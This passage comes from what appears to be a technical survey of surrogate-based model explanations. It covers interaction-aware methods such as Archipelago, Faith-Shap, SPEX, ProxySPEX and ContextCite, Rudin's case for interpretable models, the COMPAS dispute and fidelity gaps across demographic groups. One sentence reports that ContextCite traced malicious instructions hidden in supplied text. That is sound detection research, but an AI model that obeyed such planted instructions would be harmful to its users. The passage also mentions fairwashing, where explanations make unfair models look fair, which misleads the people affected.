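It also didn't test whether people understood the result. The studies of LIME-SUP, MASALA and neural decision trees didn't either; they measure how well a surrogate matches the model and, in some cases, how stable it is. *LIMEtree* includes a pilot user study, but it was meant to capture people's preferences, and people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model. The experiments on explanation length found that showing weights helped people predict a model with two features but not one with eight, so 105 coefficients may not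 be more useful than 14, even if they fit better.

### Going back to one number per feature

HF-LIME keeps its explanation short by reducing its surrogate to a list of contributions, and the neural tree can likewise be summarised by its slopes at x. But the fidelity scores are for the full surrogates, so the summary the user receives may be no better than a linear explanation.

A quadratic surrogate can give exactly the same feature weights as a linear one. If the samples come from a normal distribution centred on x, the squares and products of the features are uncorrelated with the features, so adding them leaves the linear weights unchanged for any f. These weights are also the slopes of the quadratic at x. R² might therefore rise from 0.33 to 1 while the applicant sees the same numbers on the printout.

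A spline's slope at x can improve on a line's because it reflects the model's behaviour on x's side of the knot instead of an average over both sides. In the earlier example, the applicant would see a slope of 0.02 per £1,000, which is correct up to £25,000. From that slope, she would still conclude that £26,500 was enough, although the surrogate gives only 0.7775 at that income.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* instead defines the contribution of each hinge function as its coefficient, then aggregates the contributions that involve the same feature or interaction. If aggregating means adding, income would get −0.02 + 0.005 = −0.015, although a higher income raises the score everywhere. The sign is wrong because the hinge (25 − income)₊ shrinks as income grows. Multiplying each coefficient by the slope of its hinge at x would correct the sign.

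Reducing a tree to feature importances can lose even more information. A feature's importance is usually the reduction in error from its splits, which has no sign. For the strict lender, with all four combinations equally common, the first split removes a third of the variance and the second removes the rest. Whichever condition is split on second therefore gets twice the importance of the other, although the lender treats them identically. The lenient lender's tree gives the same two numbers. A linear surrogate at least gave the conditions equal weights. The tree's rules would have shown which lender required both conditions.

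A tester can measure how much fidelity the summary preserves by using its numbers as the weights of a linear model, fitting the intercept, and calculating that model's RMSE and R² on the same fresh samples. For a quadratic surrogate sampled symmetrically around x, the scores would be only as good as the linear surrogate's.

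## Surrogates with explicit interaction terms

A surrogate over on/off features can report an interaction directly if it includes products of features. For two features, this gives

g = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₁₂z₁z₂

Adding the single product term z₁z₂ to the linear surrogate lets it reproduce both lenders from the earlier example exactly. The strict lender is z₁z₂ and the lenient lender is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, so the interaction weight w₁₂ is +1 for the strict lender and −1 for the lenient one.

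The product also changes the meaning of each single weight, which is now the effect of meeting one condition while failing the other. Both single weights are 0 for the strict lender, because meeting only one condition does not help the applicant. If an applicant who meets both conditions stops meeting the first, g falls by w₁ + w₁₂, which is 1 for the strict lender and 0 for the lenient one.

### The number of candidate interactions

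With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 75 million groups of five. A surrogate with a constant and a term for each feature and each pair has 5,051 coefficients, slightly more than the 5,000 perturbed copies that LIME scores by default for tabular data. A document with a thousand distinct words has 499,500 pairs. A program therefore needs a way to choose which interaction terms to include.

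### Testing pairs before assigning credit

One option is to test the pairs first. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, propose a framework called Archipelago, which calculates for each pair

f(both present) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

It does this once with all the other features at their actual values and once with them at a neutral baseline, such as blank words. The strength of the interaction is the average of the two squared results, scaled by how far the two features moved. Many queries are shared by several pairs, so 100 features need about 10,100 queries.

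Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs. If income interacts with debts and debts interact with age, all three features become one group. The group's attribution is f with only that group at its actual values, minus f at the baseline.

A group's attribution and interaction can have opposite signs. For the lenient lender, the pair's attribution is +1 and its interaction is −1. Tsang and colleagues give the example of a review containing "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the score, but the second lowers it little further once the first is there, so the interaction is positive. A reader who saw a positive number beside "bad, awful" would probably misunderstand it.

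Archipelago can miss an interaction that requires some features to be present and others to be absent. Suppose a fraud check flags applications that have features 1 and 2 but lack features 3 and 4, and the application being explained has all four. Archipelago finds the pair 1–2 and the pair 3–4 but doesn't connect them. It gives the first pair an attribution of 1 and the second pair 0, although the check flags neither this application nor an empty one. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, because a blank should carry no meaning. That assumption is reasonable for deleted words, but less so for a form where a missing signature matters.

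### The best-fitting polynomial

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead includes every product up to a chosen order ℓ and looks for the polynomial that best fits f. A copy that keeps s of the d features gets a weight proportional to

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With ten features, a copy that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The polynomial must also match f exactly when all the features are present and when all are absent.

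The choice of weights follows from four requirements:

- **Linearity:** the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable features get equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects f gets no credit, alone or in a group.
- **Efficiency:** the terms add up to the difference between f with all the features and f with none.

The paper proves that, for each order ℓ, only one best-fitting polynomial meets all four conditions. When ℓ = 1, its weights are the ordinary Shapley values.

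If f contains interactions of order higher than ℓ, the polynomial has to spread their effect over smaller groups of features. For a lender that approves only applicants who meet all three conditions, the second-order polynomial gives each pair of conditions a weight of +1/2 and each single condition −1/6. Meeting a condition never hurts an applicant, so the negative weights come entirely from leaving out the three-way interaction.

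### SPEX

Listing every product becomes impractical for long inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those without listing the rest. They write f as a Fourier sum over groups of features:

f(m) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of features in S that m keeps)

Here m is a mask, which specifies the features to keep, and F(S) is the coefficient of group S. The strict lender's coefficients are 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each single condition and 1/4 for the pair. If masks keep each feature with probability one half, F(S)² is the variance that group S contributes in the functional ANOVA.

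For an input of about 100 words, the program works as follows:

1. It draws eight random masks, combines them in all 256 possible ways and runs f on each combination. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats this 40 times, each time switching a fixed set of words from kept to masked or the reverse. A switch reverses the sign of F(S) if it affects an odd number of words in S, so the pattern of signs identifies S. The sets come from an error-correcting code, which allows the program to identify S even if a few signs are wrong.
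3. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it, which may expose further coefficients.

The whole design uses three independent draws of the eight masks, so it needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. Inputs of 974 to 1,992 words need only 43,008. For 11 words the stated number is 16,128, but only 2,048 different masks exist, so it would be simpler to try them all.

Kang and colleagues measure fidelity by R² on 10,000 random masks per input. Sentiment is a dataset of film reviews, and DROP and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets. The features are words in Sentiment and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The additive column gives the R² of LIME or Banzhaf values, whichever is higher. The next column gives the R² of a polynomial with a term for every pair of features, where they could compute one.

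| Data | Features | Additive | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

SPEX beats the additive surrogates in every row, sometimes by a lot. Where the comparison is possible, though, pairs usually provide most of the gain, and in the last row the polynomial with all pairs scores slightly higher than SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when the number of pairs becomes too large.

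These scores measure fit over a very wide neighbourhood. The test masks remove about half of the input, and for a 100-word input, fewer than one mask in 50,000 keeps more than 70 words. A surrogate with an R² of 0.87 on such fragments might do better or worse on a review with two words changed.

One of the paper's examples tests the explanation against the model's accuracy, which matters to users, though on only one prompt. Llama 3.2 3B answered an altered trolley problem correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, whereas SHAP gave mostly positive values to the words around "pulling" and "lever". Removing the last sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

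### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a pattern in the interactions that SPEX found. When a large group had a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one member usually did too. In 20 inputs from each of two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

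Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, because they add features one split at a time. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. It runs f on random masks. For n features, the experiments use between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.
2. It fits boosted trees to the outputs, choosing their settings by cross-validation.
3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit on two datasets.
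4. It refits those coefficients to f's outputs by regression if this improves the cross-validated error.

The conversion starts at the leaves. At each split, the program averages the two branches' coefficients for each group of features and assigns half their difference to that group with the split feature added. The strict lender's tree splits on income and then, on the high-income side, on payment record. The second split gives coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for payment record. Combining these with the refusal branch, which is always 0, gives the same four coefficients as before.

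ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries, although fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was three to five times. Its R² was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso surrogate without interaction terms. The lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that its linear form limited its fidelity. Butler and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose which features to remove to change the model's output most. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso.

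The method depends on the hierarchy, and the boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no related smaller ones. The fraud check that flags a case when exactly one of two features is present is a small example of the same problem, because neither feature has any effect on average.

### Comparisons from 2026

An interaction calculated from a surrogate describes the surrogate and may be wrong about f. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP fits trees to f's outputs, but it calculates the trees' interactions with a faster exact method and can then estimate a correction from the differences between f's outputs and the trees'. On 54 datasets, its interaction values were closer to the true ones than those of ProxySPEX or KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression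 method for Shapley interactions. This result doesn't show that its surrogate predicts f better.

The correction can make matters worse, because its noise grows quickly with the size of the groups. For groups of up to k features out of n, Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when n is below 30 or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 100 features, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 queries. They also find that a plain linear regression with product terms is often competitive when the list of products is short enough to fit.

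### ContextCite and the case for staying linear

Some tasks may not need interaction terms. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) identifies which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. The program deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement each time, converts it to log-odds and fits a lasso surrogate. In one example, 32 of these random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The lasso can work with so few because most statements depended on only a handful of sentences.

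The main test of ContextCite's fidelity is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For each random deletion, the tester adds up the weights of the remaining sentences. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities, so a score of 1 means that g ranks the deletions correctly. ContextCite scored high on three datasets with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In a second test, deleting its top-ranked sentences lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention weights, gradients or text similarity.

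A high LDS doesn't rule out strong interactions. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.01 without sentences A and B, 0.03 with A, 0.02 with B and 0.90 with both. An additive surrogate puts all four cases in the right order, so its LDS is 1. But its R² on the log-odds scale is 0.79, and its separate weights don't show that the statement is likely only when both sentences are present.

This may explain why SPEX found additive surrogates inadequate on HotpotQA, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used. Additive surrogates had an R² of 0.38 to 0.53 in Kang and colleagues' tests. A least-squares surrogate with an R² of 0.53 has a correlation of 0.73 with f, so it could rank deletions fairly well and still miss nearly half the variance. ContextCite also explains one sentence of an answer at a time and uses log-odds, which removes interactions that come only from the probability scale, while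 SPEX explains the whole answer and uses its log-probability.

A linear surrogate is probably enough when the user wants to know which sentences to look at and a few of them dominate. For example, when Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time. A linear surrogate is less suitable for predicting what happens if the user removes a sentence. If two sentences state the same fact, both can get positive weights, but deleting just one may change nothing. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes redundant text as a structural cause of failure for methods that score each part separately.

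*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of statements through conversations with AI agents, uses ContextCite as one of its scorers. This takes 64 model runs per call, compared with one for attention-based scores.

### What "absent" means

Every product term depends on how the program represents a missing feature. ContextCite deletes sentences, while SPEX replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word, and a model may react differently to each. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) notes that some models may have no input that represents absence, so explanations that rely on such an input may be unsuitable for them.

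Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an interaction. The earlier loan of £10,000 at 5% costs £500 a year in interest. With a baseline of no loan at 0%, neither feature contributes anything alone, and the interaction is +£500. With a baseline of £12,000 at 4%, the smaller loan contributes −£80, the higher rate contributes +£120 and the interaction is −£20. Both explanations are correct, but they describe changes from different baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a similar example for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each feature's change from the baseline by f's average slope for that feature along the path from the baseline to the input. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the credit from 1/2 for each feature to 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

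The interaction between two features can also depend on the values of the others. For the lender with three conditions, the interaction between the first two is 1 if the applicant meets the third and 0 if she doesn't. The Banzhaf interaction averages these to 1/2. Anyone who reports "income × payment record: 0.5" needs to state whether the value is an average or applies to one setting of the other features.

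### What a user can learn from the terms

If both features raise the output, a positive interaction usually means they work better together, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. When both features lower the output, as "bad" and "awful" did, the signs are reversed. Printing the model's output for all four combinations of a pair would avoid this confusion.

Even a correct list of effects may not match the rule someone intended the model to learn. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a text classifier by adding pairs of invented words to its training data. Each pair determined the label only when both words appeared together. The model learned to give the right label, but each word alone still moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4, compared with about 17 for the joint term. A method that reported some effect for each word would therefore be right about the model,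 even though the words had no individual effect in the planted rule.

Two hundred coefficients are also too many to read. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single weights, but neither paper tests whether people understand them. It is more practical to use the surrogate for a specific question, such as which three words would change the answer most if removed. The user can then check the result with one more query to f.

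## How unfaithful surrogates can mislead audits of high-stakes models

A poor surrogate does the most harm when somebody relies on it to decide whether a model is fair or safe. A developer who doubts a weight can change the input and run f again, but a judge, a doctor or a loan applicant often has only the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models in such settings instead of explaining black boxes. Interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a points system, are simple enough for people to follow directly.

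### Rudin's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere. If it agreed everywhere, nobody would need the model.
2. Users can't tell where the disagreements are. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.
3. Agreement in output doesn't show that the explanation uses the same features as the model.
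4. An interpretable model is usually about as accurate as the black box, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

The first three premises are about the risks of explanations. The case for abandoning black boxes also depends on the fourth premise, because a hospital might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation if the only alternative were a much less accurate model.

### Which premises apply to local surrogates

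The first premise is about global surrogates. A bank's model could be exactly linear for incomes between £20,000 and £30,000 and very complicated elsewhere. A local surrogate fitted inside that range would match the model exactly there, but the bank couldn't use it to replace the model. Local surrogates don't have to contain errors, although most do, as the R² figures in earlier sections show.

Even a global surrogate can occasionally match a black box perfectly. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if it is secret, and a secret model may be simple. Finding a surrogate that matched it everywhere would be useful to an auditor.

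The second premise depends on what the user has access to. With a global surrogate, anyone who has the outputs of both the model f and the surrogate g can see whether they disagree about a particular case. With a local surrogate, agreement at x reveals little, but a tester who can query f can check each explanation on fresh perturbed copies of x and discard the ones that fit badly. If 10% of explanations fail, the other 90% are still useful to that tester, but an applicant with only a printout can't tell the good explanations from the bad.

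Rudin illustrates the third premise with a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested after release from prison. The model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race, an accurate surrogate could still contain the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black."

This error can arise when someone fits a surrogate to real cases, in which age, criminal history and race vary together. It is much less likely with LIME on tabular data, because LIME alters each feature independently and a feature that f ignores gets a weight close to zero. The premise therefore applies to most global surrogates and to local methods such as MAPLE that fit real cases. These surrogates can also hide a protected feature behind a correlated one.

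### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Northpointe, which sells it, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records.

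ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether COMPAS rated a defendant medium or high risk rather than low. The features are sex, race, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features.

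ProPublica's regression of COMPAS scores is a global linear surrogate on the log-odds scale, with the same weights for every defendant. It is not a test of LIME or any other local method. ProPublica couldn't query COMPAS with altered inputs, so it had to use the scores of real people.

The 45% figure depends on the defendant's other characteristics. The published coefficients produce it for a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. His predicted probability of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With ten prior offences, the probabilities are 76% and 84%, so the relative increase is only 10%. The surrogate's weight for race is the same in both cases, but it produces a smaller relative increase when the probability is already high.

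### A different curve for age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that ProPublica's conclusion about race depends on a wrong assumption about age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls linearly with age. If that were correct, the lowest raw scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because they should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors.

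Rudin and colleagues found that the lower edge of the general risk scores, plotted against age, forms a curve. It falls by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. They treated this curve as age's contribution, subtracted it from everyone's score, and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race.

| Model of the remainder | RMSE without race | RMSE with race |
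|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

The reply has a valid point, but it overstates ProPublica's mistake. The preprint says that ProPublica assumed linearity in age, but ProPublica used age bands, which can roughly capture a curve. In the journal version, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say instead that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". Even with bands, the race coefficient would absorb part of the effect of age if Black defendants were younger than white defendants within the 25-to-45 band. They were younger overall, with a median age of 27 when assessed, compared with 33 for white defendants.

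The comparison of errors doesn't show how large that part is. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data, they kept the age bands and got a race coefficient of 0.521. Refitting the same regression with a detailed age curve would have tested their explanation more directly.

A small improvement in RMSE can also hide a meaningful effect. In the linear model, adding race reduced the mean squared error by about 3.5%. Roughly half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black, so if race were unrelated to the other features, that reduction would correspond to a difference of about 0.21 points between Black defendants and everyone else. On the estimated curve, four years of age make about the same difference for someone under 33. If race were correlated with the other features, the difference between the groups could be larger.

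Neither analysis can establish why such a difference exists. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but its score uses answers to questions about education, work and substance abuse, which the researchers didn't have. If these answers differ by race, a surrogate that includes race uses it as a proxy for them. The race coefficient would then be evidence that average scores differ by race among otherwise similar defendants, which could matter to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica overstated its result when it said its test had "isolated the effect of race".

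The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues is itself a surrogate for Northpointe's secret model. It assumes that the people with the lowest scores at each age have no risk points from the missing questions, which only Northpointe could confirm.

When several surrogates are plausible, an auditor can report the range of results across them. Rudin and colleagues mention that Fisher and others considered all models that approximate COMPAS well and found the ones that rely on race most and least. An auditor who found a wide range would know that the data can't settle how much COMPAS relies on race.

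### The answers from Northpointe and ProPublica

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a rejoinder, quotes parts of Northpointe's reply. The company called the formula in its guide an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. It did little to defend the straight line, which suggests that the reconstruction was right about the curve.

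Northpointe's other objections are more damaging. It pointed out that the models labelled as excluding age still included age at first arrest, so they were a poor test of whether the remainder depended on age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on that variable by itself. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer, so their earlier suggestion that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history is less secure.

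ProPublica also had evidence that didn't require a surrogate. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe objected that this ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the regression had adjusted for those differences, so the defence of these figures also relied partly on the surrogate.

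Rudin and colleagues tested how large a racial gap in false alarms age alone could produce. They used a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with about 21 points for COMPAS. Age differences can therefore produce a sizeable gap, though this comparison doesn't show that they explain all of the gap in COMPAS. People could also disagree about whether a gap caused by age is fair, and a more accurate surrogate wouldn't resolve that.

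### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

High average fidelity can also mislead an auditor, because it can hide poor fidelity for some demographic groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations match a model equally well across these groups. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, then explained the models with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global ones (a generalised additive model and a small decision tree).

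The table gives their results for LIME, in percentage points. Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model make the same decision. Signed error is the surrogate's output minus the model's, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

| Outcome and groups | Logistic regression: fidelity gap between groups | Neural network: fidelity gap between groups | Neural network: worst group below average | Neural network: gap in average signed error |
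|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (5 groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending, by race (2 groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The fidelity gaps were small for logistic regression, whose shape a linear surrogate can follow. For the neural networks, they were large on two datasets and small on the others. The global surrogates also had large gaps on the bar-exam data, where fidelity to the neural network was 11.5 to 13.5 points below average for the worst group.

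The worst explanations don't always go to the minority group, as Balagopalan and colleagues note, so the disadvantaged group may not be the one an auditor expects. With two groups, dividing the worse group's shortfall by the gap between groups gives the share of people in the better-explained group. For the income data, this is 6.9/20.6, or about a third. Women make up about a third of that dataset, so LIME must have matched the model better for women. This is probably because the model predicts a high income for few women, which makes its predictions for them easy for a surrogate to match.

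SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, but this isn't evidence that its explanations are equally good for everyone. The fidelity formula compares the surrogate's output with f's only at the input being explained, where SHAP with every feature always matches f. For the same reason, the LIME figures don't measure how well the surrogate fits anyone's neighbourhood. When the researchers restricted the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

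*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), by Dai and colleagues, compares six explanation methods on three datasets and considers stability, consistency and sparsity as well as fidelity. It reports that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were more likely than the other methods to show disparities between groups. SHAP can therefore look perfectly fair or comparatively unfair, depending on which property the tester measures.

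### When a fidelity gap changes a fairness audit

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result about auditing a model through its surrogate, using the demographic parity gap (the difference between two groups' acceptance rates) to measure unfairness. The surrogate's gap equals the model's gap plus the difference between the groups' average signed errors.

For example, suppose a bank accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. A surrogate wrongly refuses 5% of all men, wrongly accepts 5% of all women, and makes no other mistakes. It accepts 55% of each group, so the bank looks fair. The surrogate agrees with the bank on 95% of each group, so reporting fidelity separately for men and women would not reveal the problem. An auditor also needs the signed errors, or should calculate acceptance rates from f's own decisions whenever these are available.

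An audit can also come close to the right answer when the fidelity gap is large. On the income data, the fidelity gap for the neural network was 20.6 points, but the gap in signed error was only 0.8. An auditor who used the surrogates to compare average outputs for men and women would have found nearly the same difference as in the network itself. The error could be larger for yes-or-no decisions if the 0.8 refers to probabilities.

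Fitting the surrogates differently helped narrow the fidelity gaps between groups in some cases. One method is to fit a linear surrogate, give more weight to the samples it gets wrong, and fit it again. This narrowed LIME's gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, although gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups before fitting a decision tree didn't help consistently. Making the model itself fairer sometimes worked better. On the bar-exam data, it reduced the tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the fairer network was less accurate overall.

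In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue more generally that nobody can determine the fairness of explanations from observational data without causal assumptions. They apply this to every method that explains a finished model from outside. This describes ProPublica's difficulty well, but it seems less of an obstacle for someone who can query f, because changing one input while holding the others fixed is an experiment on the model. Such an experiment still can't show how race affects a person's education or income before those values reach the model.

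They also argue that giving groups similar attributions is necessary but not sufficient for fairness, since people must also be equally able to understand and act on them. For example, two applicants might get equally accurate weights for income, but only one may be able to earn more.

### How misleading explanations affect trust

Even experts may not notice these errors. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that misleading explanations could lead experts in the relevant field to trust a problematic model. Auditors presumably have similar expertise, so this finding is more relevant to audits than findings from students or online workers. Lakkaraju and Bastani also stress that an explanation can have high fidelity and still fail to reflect the model's biases.

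Accurate explanations can also change judgments of fairness. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. People considered some styles inherently less fair, while others increased their confidence that the algorithm was fair. The styles also differed in how well they exposed model-wide problems and problems in individual cases. People's prior views about algorithmic fairness influenced their reactions too. An audit panel's verdict could therefore depend partly on which style of explanation it sees.

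In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, even an accurate view of a simple model could make people worse at noticing its mistakes. These studies are good evidence that people don't reliably detect bad explanations by reading them, but they don't establish how often misleading explanations occur in real audits. An organisation can also deliberately use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing.

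### What approximate explanations are good for

In her second premise, Rudin treats an explanation as either trustworthy or not. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues for a graded standard instead, because a yes-or-no definition of faithfulness may be unrealistic to meet. How faithful an explanation must be depends on the task. A surrogate that misses a quarter of f's variation could be adequate for finding the main influences on a score, but not for telling an applicant exactly how much more she must earn.

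Approximate explanations are particularly useful for finding gross errors. In the 2016 wolf and husky study, LIME's explanations led most students to notice that the classifier relied on snow. An explanation like this doesn't have to be accurate in detail, because the tester can check it by removing the snow and running the model again, and loses only a little time if the suspicion is wrong.

Surrogate explanations can suggest that a model has a fault, but it is much harder to use them to show that it has none. A regulator who reads 200 explanations and finds no mention of postcode has learned little about whether the model uses it if the surrogates could have left it out.

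Rudin comes close to accepting this use. One of the paper's examples is a medical network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Rudin says an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can look plausible but contain little information. In one example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as a map of the evidence that it shows a flute. Showing only the map for the correct label would make the explanation seem more informative than it is. An auditor can guard against this by asking for explanations of wrong labels too.

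### Whether an interpretable model is available

The fourth premise is well supported for tabular data with meaningful features. On the Broward County data, a three-rule list based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to COMPAS's. In a 2018 competition on credit data, entrants had to build a black box and explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

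Some cases are exceptions, or at least less clear. When Rudin and colleagues predicted general reoffending without using race, logistic regression was wrong 33.0% of the time and a support vector machine 29.8%. Adding race raised the support vector machine's error to 31.3%, so some of the difference between the two models is probably noise. Eshbaugh's neural network also predicted medical costs better than linear regression did. A more flexible interpretable model might have closed that gap, but this would need to be tested.

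Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that interpretable models exist. A finite dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied set of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this plausible argument as a conjecture. It doesn't help an organisation find the simple model, and the search can take a lot of computing and expert time.

Simple models have a further advantage because people can check the inputs. Rudin estimates that if COMPAS needs more than 130 answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, most questionnaires contain an error. For 130 answers, the figure would be 73%. However, equivant (formerly Northpointe) says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questions measure defendants' needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most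 26 of them, which would reduce the figure to 23%, still a high error rate for decisions about someone's freedom.

The argument is weaker for images and text. Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training data, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. Its accuracy was close to that of the networks it was based on. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a user can see which parts it matched but not why it scored them as similar. For large language models, no interpretable replacement of comparable ability appears to exist. Refusing to use approximate explanations there would leave testers with less information about the models people use.

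Rudin's weaker policy proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems reasonable for a bank that scores loan applications using tabular data. If a points system were as accurate as the bank's black box, the bank would have little reason to give the applicant an approximate explanation. If the black box were clearly more accurate, the bank could report the difference, and a regulator could weigh it against the errors in the explanations.

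## Whether an outsider can verify an explanation

A bank that explains its own refusals has a reason to make them look fair, so applicants and regulators may want to check the explanations themselves. How hard this is depends mostly on whether they can run the bank's model on inputs they choose.

### An auditor who can't query the model

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse an auditor with very little access. The audit has four steps:

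1. The auditor chooses an error threshold γ.
2. The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the real data, such as n past loan applications.
3. For each input x, the bank supplies its decision f(x) and an explanation, which consists of a region Rₓ and a simple classifier gₓ.
4. The auditor estimates L_γ, the share of applicants for whom the local loss (how often gₓ and f disagree inside Rₓ) is at least γ.

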